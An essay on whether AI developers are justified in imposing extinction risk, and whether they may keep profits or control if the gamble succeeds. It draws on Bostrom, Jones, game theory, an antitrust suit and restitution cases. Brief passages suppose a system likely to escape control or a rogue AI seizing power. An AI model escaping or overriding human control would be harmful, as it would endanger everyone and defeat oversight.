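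The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), who helped persuade people that superintelligence could cause extinction, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even a large risk might be worth taking. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

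He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence produced treatments that kept everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. Most of this comes from the figure of 1,400. If the treatments added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. That is still higher than the estimates that Hubinger and Amodei have given.

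This is a serious argument, especially when the risk is small. A one in a million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, as many as occur worldwide every 68 minutes. A developer could reply that bringing forward a cure for all disease by two hours would prevent more deaths than that, though Häggström doubts that such calculations are reliable for tiny probabilities. At a 10% risk, the 800 million expected deaths equal about 13 years of deaths from every cause, so the cure would have to arrive about 13 years earlier to prevent as many.

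Bostrom also asks how long it would be worth waiting for a safer system. Let d be the yearly death rate now, s the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. During a wait, people die who might have been saved, but the risk to everyone else falls. His formula implies that the two balance, and the launch should go ahead, when the risk has dropped to

(d − s)/(d + r).

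He sets the death rate d at 2.5% a year, because people dying at that constant rate would live another 40 years on average. In reality, most people die old. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The table shows, for each death rate, how long it is best to wait before launching a system that would have a 10% chance of killing everyone if launched today.

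| How fast the risk falls | Death rate now | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half each year | 2.5% | 1.6 years | 3.4% |
| By half each year | 0.8% | 3.3 years | 1.0% |
| By a tenth each year | 2.5% | None | 10% |
| By a tenth each year | 0.8% | 4.5 years | 6.2% |

For a risk of the size that Hubinger fears, Bostrom's simplest model supports a delay of several years once it uses the actual death rate. His other models allow for people caring less about distant years and for most people refusing a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it. Those changes mostly lengthen the delay by a modest amount.

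His most detailed model assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly planned pause could backfire, for example by moving work to less scrupulous countries or into military programmes, or by becoming permanent. These are good reasons to plan a pause carefully, but they do not show that people must accept a 10% risk now.

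### Riches or longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) weighed the risk of extinction against economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth from 2% a year, the American average for the past 150 years, to 10%, but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. People should stop using the AI once the value they place on a year of life, as a multiple of their yearly spending, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is ten. He estimates that this multiple is about six for Americans, who value a year of life at about $250,000. If the yearly risk is 2%, the limit falls to five, and they should stop immediately.

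As people get richer, the multiple rises, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra money. How long they should run the AI depends on how fast it rises. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, so that even infinite wealth could add only a limited amount to well-being, they should stop after four and a half years, which would make them 57% richer with a 4% chance of extinction.

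In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the technology. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| How fast extra income loses its value | 10% growth only | 10% growth, and life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Economists usually think one of the lower two rows is closer to how people behave. In those rows, wealth cannot justify a 10% risk of extinction, and even infinite wealth would raise the limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%. Longer life can justify a much higher risk, because people are then accepting a chance of death now in return for a lower chance of death later.

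The developers' case therefore depends on medical gains, and it is strongest if only superintelligence could bring them about. Bostrom accepts that if weaker or specialised AI found a treatment for ageing, people could reasonably wait longer for superintelligence, perhaps 50 years in one of his examples. Jones notes that his own calculation omits the option of delaying until the risk is lower. The calculation also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would dispute.

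### Who chooses the operation

Jones imagines a single planner who adds up everyone's well-being, and Bostrom starts with the average person. Both methods combine people who would accept the risk with people who would refuse it. A healthy ten-year-old in a rich country already has a yearly chance of death below the 0.07% that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. In his simplest model, she loses nothing by waiting, and should want researchers to keep reducing the risk for as long as she stays that healthy. A patient with two years to live should want an immediate launch even at a 40% risk. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and argues that a policy prioritising the worst off should move faster.

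In real surgery, a surgeon who believes that an operation would improve a patient's chances may recommend it, but may not perform it if the patient refuses. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complained that Bostrom does not mention consent, and asked for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also noted that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many people alive today care about.

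Häggström expects most people to reject outright the idea of risking an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Neither offers survey evidence. Polls in 2025 and 2026 found that most Americans want AI development to slow down or meet conditions, but pollsters did not ask whether they would accept the risk in exchange for 1,400 years of life.

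Developers can more plausibly reply that waiting also imposes a risk on people without their consent. The dying patient never agreed to a pause and may not survive it, so a healthy majority should not simply ignore the patient's interests. But the disease would cause the patient's death, whereas the company would cause the child's. Most people think a doctor may not give a healthy child a drug with a 10% chance of killing her in order to develop a cure for someone else, even if the cure would save more lives than the trial took. Someone who rejects that distinction and cares only about total benefits and harms still has to explain why a company should be the one to weigh them. The company's owners gain more than other people do if the venture succeeds, so they have reason to accept more danger. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly concluded that selfish actors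 who value their own survival should be willing to take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

### If a careful developer stops

The argument that a rival would build superintelligence anyway does not depend on the benefits being worth the danger. Carlsmith held that only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence could justify trying to build it. He did not believe that its medical and economic benefits currently justified the risk of any company building it. He thought this was probably true even for people who care only about themselves, since they too would be better off waiting a few years for better safety research.

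He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because a leading developer can study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, publish what it finds, set an example for the industry and press for regulation. But he was less sure of this than he wanted to be, and he distrusted any version of the argument that relied on Anthropic making crippling commercial sacrifices.

A simple calculation shows what has to be true for the argument to work. Suppose a careful company's system has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a careless rival's has a 10% chance. If the careful company stays out, the danger is 10%. If it builds its system first and the rival gives up, the danger falls to 5%. But if both build, and the risks are independent, the danger is

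1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%.

Joining the race therefore lowers the danger only if there is at least a 47% chance that the rival gives up, or if the careful company's example and research cut the rival's risk roughly in half. Anthropic's main rivals have not given up since it started in 2021, so Anthropic's defenders have to rely mostly on its influence over how other companies behave, which is hard to measure.

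The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, hears of a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses the job, it will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. Williams thought that a person's convictions should count for something in such a decision, and that it was too simple to tell George to take the job because the results would be better. Even someone who thinks George should take the job could hardly call him a benefactor of the people the weapons might kill.

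Coxon complained that this reasoning keeps researchers racing towards hazards they can see. The Next Web called their position a trap, in which nobody thinks stopping alone would help, because it would leave the field to whoever worries least. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each continue because the other two do, each company gives the others an excuse to continue.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

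People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by being selfish whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. If that is right, no developer can expect a promise to hold without enforcement. But a developer who says "we would stop if the others did" is describing what game theorists call an assurance game. The numbers below are one company's ratings of each outcome, where higher is better.

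| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| This company builds and its rival stops | 4 | 2 |
| Both stop | 3 | 3 |
| Both build | 1 | 1 |
| This company stops and its rival builds | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the company should build regardless of what its rival does, because building gives it 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. In the assurance game, it should build only if its rival builds. If the rival stops, the company prefers to stop too, because it does not want to risk extinction just to win. Two companies with these preferences need only a reliable way to check on each other for both to stop.

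A developer who sincerely argues that rivals would build the technology anyway is committed to looking for an agreement with them. A company that would keep building it even if its rivals stopped, to get rich or to lead the industry, can't use the argument as an excuse. Carlsmith dismissed one version of it, in which people say that others will build the technology anyway and that they themselves want to be part of the action.

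Some philosophers would go further and say that a developer should follow the rule it wants every developer to follow, which means stopping now. Carlsmith replied that some participants say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so one company's restraint would not influence them. He is probably right about unilateral restraint, but this makes the enforceable limits on everyone that he supports more important. He also thought that Anthropic might one day have to leave the race even if no one else did, and wished he were more confident that it would.

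### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

In September 2026 the leading companies began to talk publicly about slowing down together. Amodei called for a slower pace and asked the American government for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors coordinate. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman supported the call and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment about evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities. She adds that there was nobody in Europe to ask for such a waiver.

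Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If four car makers agreed to postpone better engines, their customers could sue, and a joint delay of better AI models looks similar in form. On 18 September, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the four plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

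The plaintiffs complain that a slowdown would harm paying subscribers. Subscribers have an interest in better products, but non-subscribers, who could also die in a catastrophe, have an interest in the slowdown, and the lawsuit does not represent them. The lawsuit also gives some support to the developers' argument, since a company that tries to coordinate a slowdown may have to defend itself in court.

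Several critics doubt that the companies need an exemption or want it for the right reasons. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety talks, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" suggests that the companies wanted to protect their lead from newcomers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

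The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among the market leaders could limit competition whether or not it made anyone safer. But it is unfair to criticise developers both for racing and for every attempt to stop. A waiver that covered only safety, with officials present and published terms, would address much of the worry.

Developers could also ask for a law that binds everyone. American courts have held since the 1960s that competitors may lobby together for legislation without breaking antitrust law, even if the legislation would hurt other companies. A legal limit on training the most dangerous systems would give each company the assurance it says it lacks, that its American rivals are held to the same limit. Developers can fairly answer that Congress might refuse and that China might not follow. But no chief executive of a leading American AI company signed the 2025 statement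 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Until developers press for binding limits as hard as they compete, their claim that rivals leave them no choice is only partly convincing.

### What the hiker may keep

Even if one of the two arguments justifies a developer in building advanced AI, it does not follow that the developer has earned anything by imposing the risk. The story of the hiker who breaks into a cabin comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978), in which the hiker stays for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the hiker was justified, but the hiker owes the owner for the food and furniture as well as the window.

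The hiker does not come to own the cabin, however sensible it was to break in. If other hikers arrived during the storm and he charged them $500 each to come inside, he would be right to let them in, but the owner would have a better claim to the money, because the hiker was permitted to use the cabin only to stay alive.

Even if an AI company would help other people, unlike the hiker, who helps only himself, people who help others in an emergency do not get whatever reward they like. In *Cotnam v. Wisdom* (1907), the Supreme Court of Arkansas held that two surgeons who operated on an unconscious man could charge his estate a reasonable fee, although he never agreed to the operation and died without waking. It also held that his wealth should not affect the fee. The surgeons, who had not put anyone else in danger, could claim payment for their work, but not a share of his estate or a say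 in how his family spent it.

The argument that someone else would build it offers even less support for a reward. If Anthropic may build superintelligence only because a careless company otherwise would, its justification is the danger it prevents, and that would hold equally well if its founders and staff earned ordinary salaries. Carlsmith accepted that holding shares in the company could distort his judgement, but he still planned to take them for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for himself and his family. He did not claim that the risk to everyone else entitled him to the shares.

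Developers can still defend their profits by pointing to contracts with investors and customers, but the emergency does not strengthen that defense. Control is harder to defend, because permission to act in an emergency lasts only as long as the emergency does. The hiker has to leave when the storm is over. If rivals agreed to stop and inspectors could confirm it, a company that had justified its work by pointing to those rivals would have to stop too, even if its investors had paid for the right to continue.

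## What remains of the developers' claim if all goes well

Suppose it is 2046 and the gamble has succeeded. Superintelligent systems have worked safely for ten years, doctors can cure Alzheimer's disease, and the catastrophe Hubinger feared never came. A woman who bought Anthropic shares for $83 each in 2026 is now very rich. When her neighbour asks why she should keep so much, she answers that she took a risk. He replies that he took one too, since he would have died if things had gone wrong.

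If bearing a risk is enough to earn a claim, a shareholder in an AI developer has one, but so do billions of other people. If people can claim only for risks they chose to take, she can point to the money she might have lost, but not to the danger of extinction, which she would have faced whether or not she bought the shares.

### What the neighbour contributed

Suppose the gains were divided among everyone who bore a risk, in proportion to their expected loss, which is the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing. If its investors had an even chance of losing it all, their expected loss was about $70 billion. For everyone else, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of about $170 trillion, using the American government's value for small risks of death, adjusted for average world income. The investors would then receive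 about 0.04% of the gains. Even if the chance of extinction had been one in a million, the public would receive about a fifth.

Developers will say that this is absurd because the neighbour contributed nothing. Investors' money paid for computers and engineers, while his exposure to danger did not help train any model. This is a sensible reply, but it bases the claim on contribution instead of risk. Bruenig contrasts his two investors, who took equal risks and got unequal returns, with two people who each build a house and both end up with one. If contribution is what counts, $83 from an investor whom the government had insured against loss would have bought the same computers and earned the same claim, so the shareholder's willingness to risk a loss no longer matters.

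A developer could combine the two ideas and say that a claim requires a productive stake, meaning something its owner puts at risk and the venture uses. That excludes the neighbour and still gives risk a role. But exposing people to danger can also be productive. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the right to do something harmful, such as making smoke, is a factor of production, like land or labour. A factory that saves $1 million a year by not fitting a filter makes that money by using its neighbours' air. If an AI company beats its rivals by launching a system three years before its researchers know how to control it, some of its profit comes from the danger people faced in those three years.

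Whether the neighbour's exposure was productive therefore depends on what the company would have lost by being more careful. If a safer method would have been just as quick and cheap, the company gained nothing from the danger, and the neighbour has no claim to a share of the gains. But then the company has no excuse for endangering him. If the company says it could not have succeeded without the danger, it admits that it used his exposure to succeed.

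The developers' best answer to the neighbour is that he has already received his share of the gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, while most of the rest went to consumers. If AI follows the same pattern, the neighbour's cure for Alzheimer's may be worth far more to him than a few shares. This is a good reply to someone who complains about unequal gains, but a weaker one to someone who got nothing from AI, and it does not help the shareholder explain why her profit is a reward for risk.

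She has a better case if she claims only for the money she chose to stake, and founders can likewise claim for the careers they risked in 2021. These claims are as strong as they would have been in a company with the same business prospects that endangered nobody. The danger to other people does not strengthen them and may weaken them.

### Whether a good outcome clears the developers

Developers might say that their claim remains intact because everything turned out well. Philosophers discuss this kind of defence as moral luck. Thomas Nagel's *Moral luck* (1976) is a reply to Bernard Williams's paper of the same name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains the puzzle. Most people accept that we can judge someone morally only for what depends on factors under their control. But suppose two conscientious drivers both forget to have their brakes checked, both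 cars' brakes fail, and a child happens to be in front of one car. Most people blame that driver more, although neither driver controlled where the child was.

Suppose two AI companies have the same evidence, do the same safety research and launch the same system with a 10% chance of killing everyone. One system turns out to be safe and the other doesn't. If recklessness depends only on what the companies could control, the one that succeeded was just as reckless as the one that failed.

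The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that someone whose attempt at murder fails is responsible for less than a murderer, because nobody died, but may be equally blameworthy. By the same reasoning, an AI company whose launch goes well has no deaths to answer for, but its decision to launch was no better than that of a company that took the same risk and caused a catastrophe. The outcome affects what the company owes for injuries, but not whether it should have taken the risk.

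A good outcome is also weak evidence that the risk was small. Suppose that in 2026 someone thought it equally likely that the chance of extinction was 10% and that it was practically zero. After a safe launch, the probability that the danger really was 10% becomes

(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%.

Twenty years of safety would have lowered this person's estimate only from 50% to 47%. By 2046 scientists might also understand why no catastrophe happened, as physicists now know why the atmosphere could not have caught fire. That could show that nobody was ever in danger, or that everyone had a narrow escape.

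The developers could find a better argument in Williams. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to make great art. Nobody can know beforehand whether he will succeed, and Williams thought that only success could justify the choice. If he was right, a founder who risked everything on superintelligence and ended disease might rightly think the choice justified. But Williams did not think that Gauguin's success had to satisfy the people he had wronged. His wife could admire the paintings and still reproach him for leaving. The neighbour can likewise be glad of his cure and still object that nobody asked him, and the founders cannot answer him by pointing to their own satisfaction.

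So the developers in 2046 may have hurt nobody and still have done wrong. If they did wrong, that might affect their claim in four ways.

### A debt alongside the return

The mildest answer is that the developers keep their return but separately owe something to the people they put at risk. A defender can point out that people treat most wrongs in business this way. If a bakery's van hits a cyclist, the bakery pays for the injury and keeps the money it made from bread.

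The Supreme Court of Minnesota applied the same idea to a deliberate and sensible choice in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A storm blew up while a steamship was unloading in Duluth, and the crew kept it tied to the dock because casting off would have been reckless. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court held that the crew had acted prudently but that the shipowner still had to pay for the damage. No one argued that the dock's owners were also entitled to a share of the voyage's profits.

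But the gamble in 2046, unlike the storm that damaged the dock, did no damage. If people owe something only after an injury, this answer lets the developers keep everything and gives the neighbour no grounds for complaint. Its defenders have to say that exposing people to the risk itself created a debt. They could say the developers owe an action, such as publishing the company's records so that everyone can learn how close they came to disaster. A driver who nearly hits someone plausibly owes at least an honest account of what happened.

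If the debt is in money, it does not stay separate from the return. Shareholders are residual claimants, so the company pays a debt of D to the public before it pays them, and instead of revenue minus fixed payments (R − C) they get

R − C − D.

At the world-income rate, the $1.5 trillion that Anthropic was worth at its listing would compensate everyone alive for a risk of about 1 in 11,500. If the company succeeds, it might be worth a hundred times as much by 2046. It could then give each person nearly $19,000, enough to compensate for a risk of a little under 1%, but its shareholders would have nothing left. On Hubinger's estimate, the company would owe more than ten times what it owned. On this answer, the developers can therefore keep their return only if the risk was tiny or they do not really owe the compensation.

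### Giving up part of the gain

Another answer is that developers should give up whatever part of their return came from exposing other people to risk. Lawyers call this disgorgement. Unlike ordinary damages, which depend on the victim's loss, disgorgement depends on the wrongdoer's gain, so it can apply even when nobody lost anything.

A good parallel is the Kentucky Court of Appeals' *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (1936). L. P. Edwards found a cave whose entrance was on his land, built a hotel beside it, and charged tourists to go in. About a third of the route ran under the land of a neighbour, F. P. Lee. Edwards's side argued that Lee had lost nothing, because his part of the cave was some 360 feet down, he could not enter, rent out or use it, and the tourists had left it exactly as it was. The court accepted that the trespass had caused no tangible loss, but it awarded Lee's side a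 third of the net profits from the tours, about $23,600 before interest, on the principle that wrongdoers must not profit from their own wrong.

Lee was in much the same position as the shareholder's neighbour. He had invested no money and made no decision, and he ended up no worse off. He had a claim because Edwards had made money by using something of Lee's without asking.

*Brief of Remedies and Restitution Scholars* (Laycock, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes many similar cases. In 1726 an English court made a child's trustee hand over the profits of a lease he had taken for himself, although the landlord had already refused to renew it for the child. In 1940 two playwrights received 20% of the profits of a film that had plagiarised their play, even though they could never have made the film themselves.

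The scholars wrote their brief for *Sripetch v. SEC*, a case about whether the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, can take a defendant's unlawful profits without proving that investors lost money. The Supreme Court held in June 2026 that it can, and cited the cave case. The decision was unanimous (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*).

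Requiring a company to give up its gains suits a successful gamble well, because the company can always afford it. Compensation for a 1% risk of extinction would cost more than the world produces in a year. The court in Kentucky also showed how to divide a profit. It counted the length of the route under Lee's land, considered which attractions drew the visitors, and left out the income from the hotel. An AI company would likewise keep its income from ordinary chatbots and give up only the extra income from launching a dangerous system before anyone knew how to control it. If a company made $900 billion by launching early and would have made $600 billion by waiting, it would owe $300 billion, or $37.50 to each person alive.

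The calculation requires knowing what would have happened if the company had waited, which nobody can measure directly. A rival might have taken the whole market, or a safer system might have sold better. But the judges in the MGM case had a similar problem, and they chose the most generous estimate of what the play had contributed.

A more serious objection is that disgorgement requires a violation of someone's rights. Lee had such a right because he owned the ground under his farm. According to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report, Volume 33, Issue 15*, a digest for American state attorneys general, the justices stressed that nobody in *Sripetch* disputed that the victims had suffered "a violation of their legally protected interests". The law gives people no general right against dangers that never hurt them. A moral argument can appeal to a moral right instead, but then the paralysis problem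 returns, since a haulage company also makes its money by endangering pedestrians. The moral right therefore has to cover only risks that people have no fair reason to accept from each other. Insiders' estimates put the risk from AI far above that from ordinary lorries, though sceptics' estimates might not.

Disgorgement is also a weak deterrent. A company that returns only its extra gain ends up no worse off than if it had behaved well, so it still has a reason to take the risk if it thinks it might keep the money.

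### Forfeiting the whole gain

Someone who finds disgorgement too lenient might say that the developers should forfeit their entire gain. The famous legal example is Elmer Palmer, who poisoned his grandfather at sixteen. His grandfather had left him a farm in his will and sometimes talked of changing it. The will was valid, and New York's statutes made no exception for murderers, but Elmer's aunts sued, and in 1889 the state's highest court gave them the farm.

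In *Riggs v. Palmer*, Judge Robert Earl wrote for the majority that the law's fundamental maxims forbid anyone to profit from his own wrong or "to acquire property by his own crime". He insisted that the ruling was no extra punishment, because it took nothing Elmer already owned and only stopped him from gaining by the murder. Applied to AI, this reasoning would give the shareholder her $83 back but no profit.

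Earl's reasoning threatens the developers' strongest defence, that they hold their gains under valid contracts. He wrote that the same maxims control contracts, and cited a case in which a man named Hunter obtained a life insurance policy on another man and then murdered him. The United States Supreme Court held that Hunter had forfeited the policy even if his motives for obtaining it were proper. A company that began with good intentions and sound contracts could likewise lose its claim through what it did later.

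The principle has limits. Elmer killed his grandfather to get the farm, whereas no AI company endangers people to profit from their deaths. New York's rule does not apply to accidental killings, self-defence or killings by people whose disability meant they lacked a culpable state of mind, according to *The Slayer Rule Revisited* (2012), a commentary by the law firm Farrell Fritz. Elmer's grandfather also died, while in the 2046 scenario the risk killed no one. A developer who took a reckless risk that turned out well is more like a drunk driver who got home safely with a van full of goods to sell. The driver should lose his licence, but few people would also take the money he made from the goods.

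The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2025), in *Back to Principles*, warns against treating the rule in Elmer's case as having one clear meaning. The rule seems obvious for murder, but lawmakers have struggled to decide whether it should apply to every kind of homicide, for example when a battered woman kills her husband. It also competes with other principles. The dissenting judges thought that courts should not rewrite a law the legislature had made, and Waldron adds the principle that the law should specify punishments explicitly. Shareholders could make both complaints. They bought their shares under laws that did not provide for forfeiture, and a court that invented it in 2046 would be punishing them for something the government had allowed.

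Total forfeiture would also treat a company that spent heavily on safety like one that spent nothing. Once a company had done enough to trigger forfeiture, it would have no financial reason to be careful. Forfeiture makes the most sense in the worst cases, in which executives knew that a system was likely to escape, hid this from everyone, and launched it to raise the share price.

### Keeping the money without the control

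The remaining answer is that even if developers are owed a return for the risks they took, that does not entitle them to control. The argument from risk was always weakest as a case for control, and having exposed people to risk without asking them is even a reason against giving developers more power over those people.

Beth drove home drunk and narrowly missed Adam. Although she hurt nobody, most people think she should lose her licence, but not her car. The licence concerns what she may do to other people in future, and her conduct that night is evidence of how she will use it. Similarly, British courts can ban a company director they find unfit from running companies for up to 15 years, but the director may still own shares.

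Another parallel comes from Earl, who borrowed an example from the English jurist William Blackstone. Blackstone imagined an act of Parliament that gave a man power to try all the cases that arose in his manor. He thought judges should read the act as not applying to cases in which the man was a party, because nobody should decide their own quarrel. When a company decides whether the danger of its next model is acceptable, it judges between its own shareholders and everyone who might die. That arrangement would be unfair even if the company had a clean record, and it is worse if the company has imposed the same danger before.

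Developers can object that control and money are hard to separate. If a regulator may forbid Anthropic to launch its most valuable model, the company's shares lose value. Knight counted both control and income as parts of ownership, but he also saw that every state taxes owners' income and limits what they may do. He thought that nobody had ever in practice advocated pure freedom of contract. To the extent that shareholders' profits depend on the company deciding alone how much danger everyone faces, they never had a secure claim to those profits.

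The stronger objection is that somebody has to be in control. The people who kept superintelligence safe for ten years know more about it than any minister, and a government that took over might be less careful or more ambitious. This is a good reason to keep experienced people in charge of the daily work. But they would then hold their position because they are competent, and they would have to satisfy others that they still are. A hospital may want its best surgeon to run the operating theatre without letting the surgeon decide which patients must have operations.

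### When the reward is part of the harm

Control differs from money as a reward because it can itself disempower people, which is part of the harm the developers risked causing. Suppose that nobody dies and AI cures most diseases, but as their reward, the founders of one company decide how everyone else may use the technology that runs the economy, the courts and the police. Everyone else is then disempowered, so the gamble has not gone well.

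If a company receives control for having endangered people, that control prolongs the danger, and if it becomes permanent, it completes the harm. Money would only let the company gain from a danger that is already over. In none of the older cases would the reward itself have continued the harm. Elmer, who murdered his grandfather to inherit his farm, would have been richer with the farm, but his inheriting it would not have harmed his grandfather further.

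Control also affects whether anyone can apply the other answers. Lorette Riggs, one of the aunts, got the farm because a court had power over Elmer, and Lee's heirs got their third of the profits because a judge could order Edwards's side to open its accounts. A legislature that decides in 2046 that AI shareholders made too much can tax them in 2047 only if it still governs them. Limits on control therefore have to come before the gamble is decided, but courts and voters can settle later how large a return is fair.

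A developer could reply that some concentrated control is necessary for a time, to stop a rogue system or a dictator from seizing power, and that the company would give it up afterwards. The Roman Republic had a similar arrangement. It appointed dictators in emergencies, normally for no more than six months, and most of them stepped down. This worked as long as other people appointed the dictator and the term had an end. In 82 BC Sulla took the office with no fixed limit after winning a civil war, and less than forty years later Julius Caesar became dictator for life. A company that chose itself, decided what counted as an emergency and judged when it was over would be acting as Sulla did.

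Enough money can also give its owner control. A shareholder with a few million dollars has little influence over a country, but a founder with several trillion could buy newspapers, fund most candidates and hire away the regulators. Money and control stay separate only while fortunes are small compared with the institutions meant to limit them. This could justify a cap on very large returns even if the developers had done nothing wrong.

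### Five hard cases

The four answers give different results for people who played different parts in the gamble. The table assumes that the gamble succeeded, and the reasons follow.

| Who is claiming | Debt alongside the return | Giving up part of the gain | Forfeiture | Denial of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer who lowered the total risk | Probably none | Little or nothing | No | Still applies |
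| A developer who sincerely thought there was no risk | Depends on whether the belief was careless | A fair price for the exposure, but not all the extra profit | No | Applies if the belief was careless |
| An investor in an index fund | None personally | A share of whatever the company gives up | No | Has almost no control to lose |
| An employee who left | For work done before leaving | Part of the later rise in their shares | Only for knowing wrongdoing | Has already given it up |
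| A company with legislative approval | Mainly to people in other countries | Mainly to people in other countries | Only if it deceived the legislature | Control only on the terms of the approval |

Suppose a careful company joined the race, shared its safety methods with everyone, and so cut the total chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. It imposed some danger of its own, but each person was safer than they would otherwise have been. The company resembles someone who acts in defence of others, and it would be perverse to make it pay people for having protected them. But it would need records that outsiders could check to prove that it had lowered the risk. Survival alone would be weak evidence, since the world would have survived 90% of the time without the company and 95% of the time with it.

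Even with proof, the company would not have earned control, just as a lifeguard who saves a swimmer doesn't get to decide where she swims next. But the record would be good evidence of competence, and a public licensing body could reasonably prefer that company to the others.

The developer who saw no danger is harder to judge. In *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, Adriana Placani and Broadhead explain that some people treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, while others treat it as a feature of the world, such as how often something happens. On the first view, if nothing limits what people may believe, the risk differs from person to person, and a developer who believed there was none took none. Some versions avoid this by requiring beliefs to fit the evidence. A developer who read the arguments, tested the system and reasonably concluded it was harmless has done what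 anyone could ask, but one who never looked is like the drivers who forgot their brakes.

The law makes a similar distinction between innocent and deliberate trespass. The Kentucky Court of Appeals noted that Edwards's trespasses were wilful, and that courts had almost always measured recovery for trespass by the land's rental value. Someone who crossed a boundary by honest mistake would usually owe a fair rent rather than lose the profits. For AI, the equivalent of rent would be the price of the risk as a reasonable outsider saw it in 2026. Someone sincere but careless would also be an odd choice to control the next system, because they would have to watch for the same danger they overlooked.

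A teacher in Ohio whose pension is in an index fund owns a little of every large company. When Anthropic joined the index, the fund automatically bought shares from existing holders, so her money went to them, not the company. She risked some savings but decided nothing, and might not know that she was a shareholder. Knight thought that most stockholders of large companies were owners in form but "merely creditors" in substance, which weakens both her responsibility and any claim she has to direct the company.

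New York's courts have stopped a wrongdoer from profiting even indirectly. In *Matter of Edwards*, decided in 2014 and unrelated to the cave, a man had killed his mother-in-law, whose estate passed to his wife. When his wife died too, the court refused to let him inherit it through her. The teacher, unlike him, is not the wrongdoer. She paid the full market price in good faith and should not have to repay her gains out of her own pocket. If the company has to give up part of its profits, though, her shares will lose value, as they would after any lawsuit, because shareholders take a company with its debts.

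An engineer who leaves an AI company in 2026 because the work has become too dangerous stops adding to the risk, even if the engineer keeps $10 million in vested shares. Similarly, under American law, people who withdraw from a conspiracy are generally not liable for what the others do afterwards, but they remain responsible for what they did before. The engineer can fairly keep the value the shares had on the day of departure, at least the part earned through work that endangered no one. If the shares rise tenfold by 2046 because the company launched the system the engineer feared, the increase comes from exposing people to the risk the engineer objected to. The engineer could sell the shares on leaving, or give the increase away. Coxon's case is simpler with respect to Anthropic, because he left before any of his shares there had vested.

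Finally, suppose a company told Congress everything it knew, Congress debated the danger and approved the project, and the system worked. Americans who voted on the losing side would have little ground to demand the company's profits. They could still ask whether Congress had the right to accept the danger for them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts its legal analysis of existential threats from the right to life, because it says all other human rights depend on that right. It argues that states have an international duty to regulate AI. If that is right, a legislature can't simply waive its citizens' protection, although it may have to choose between dangers.

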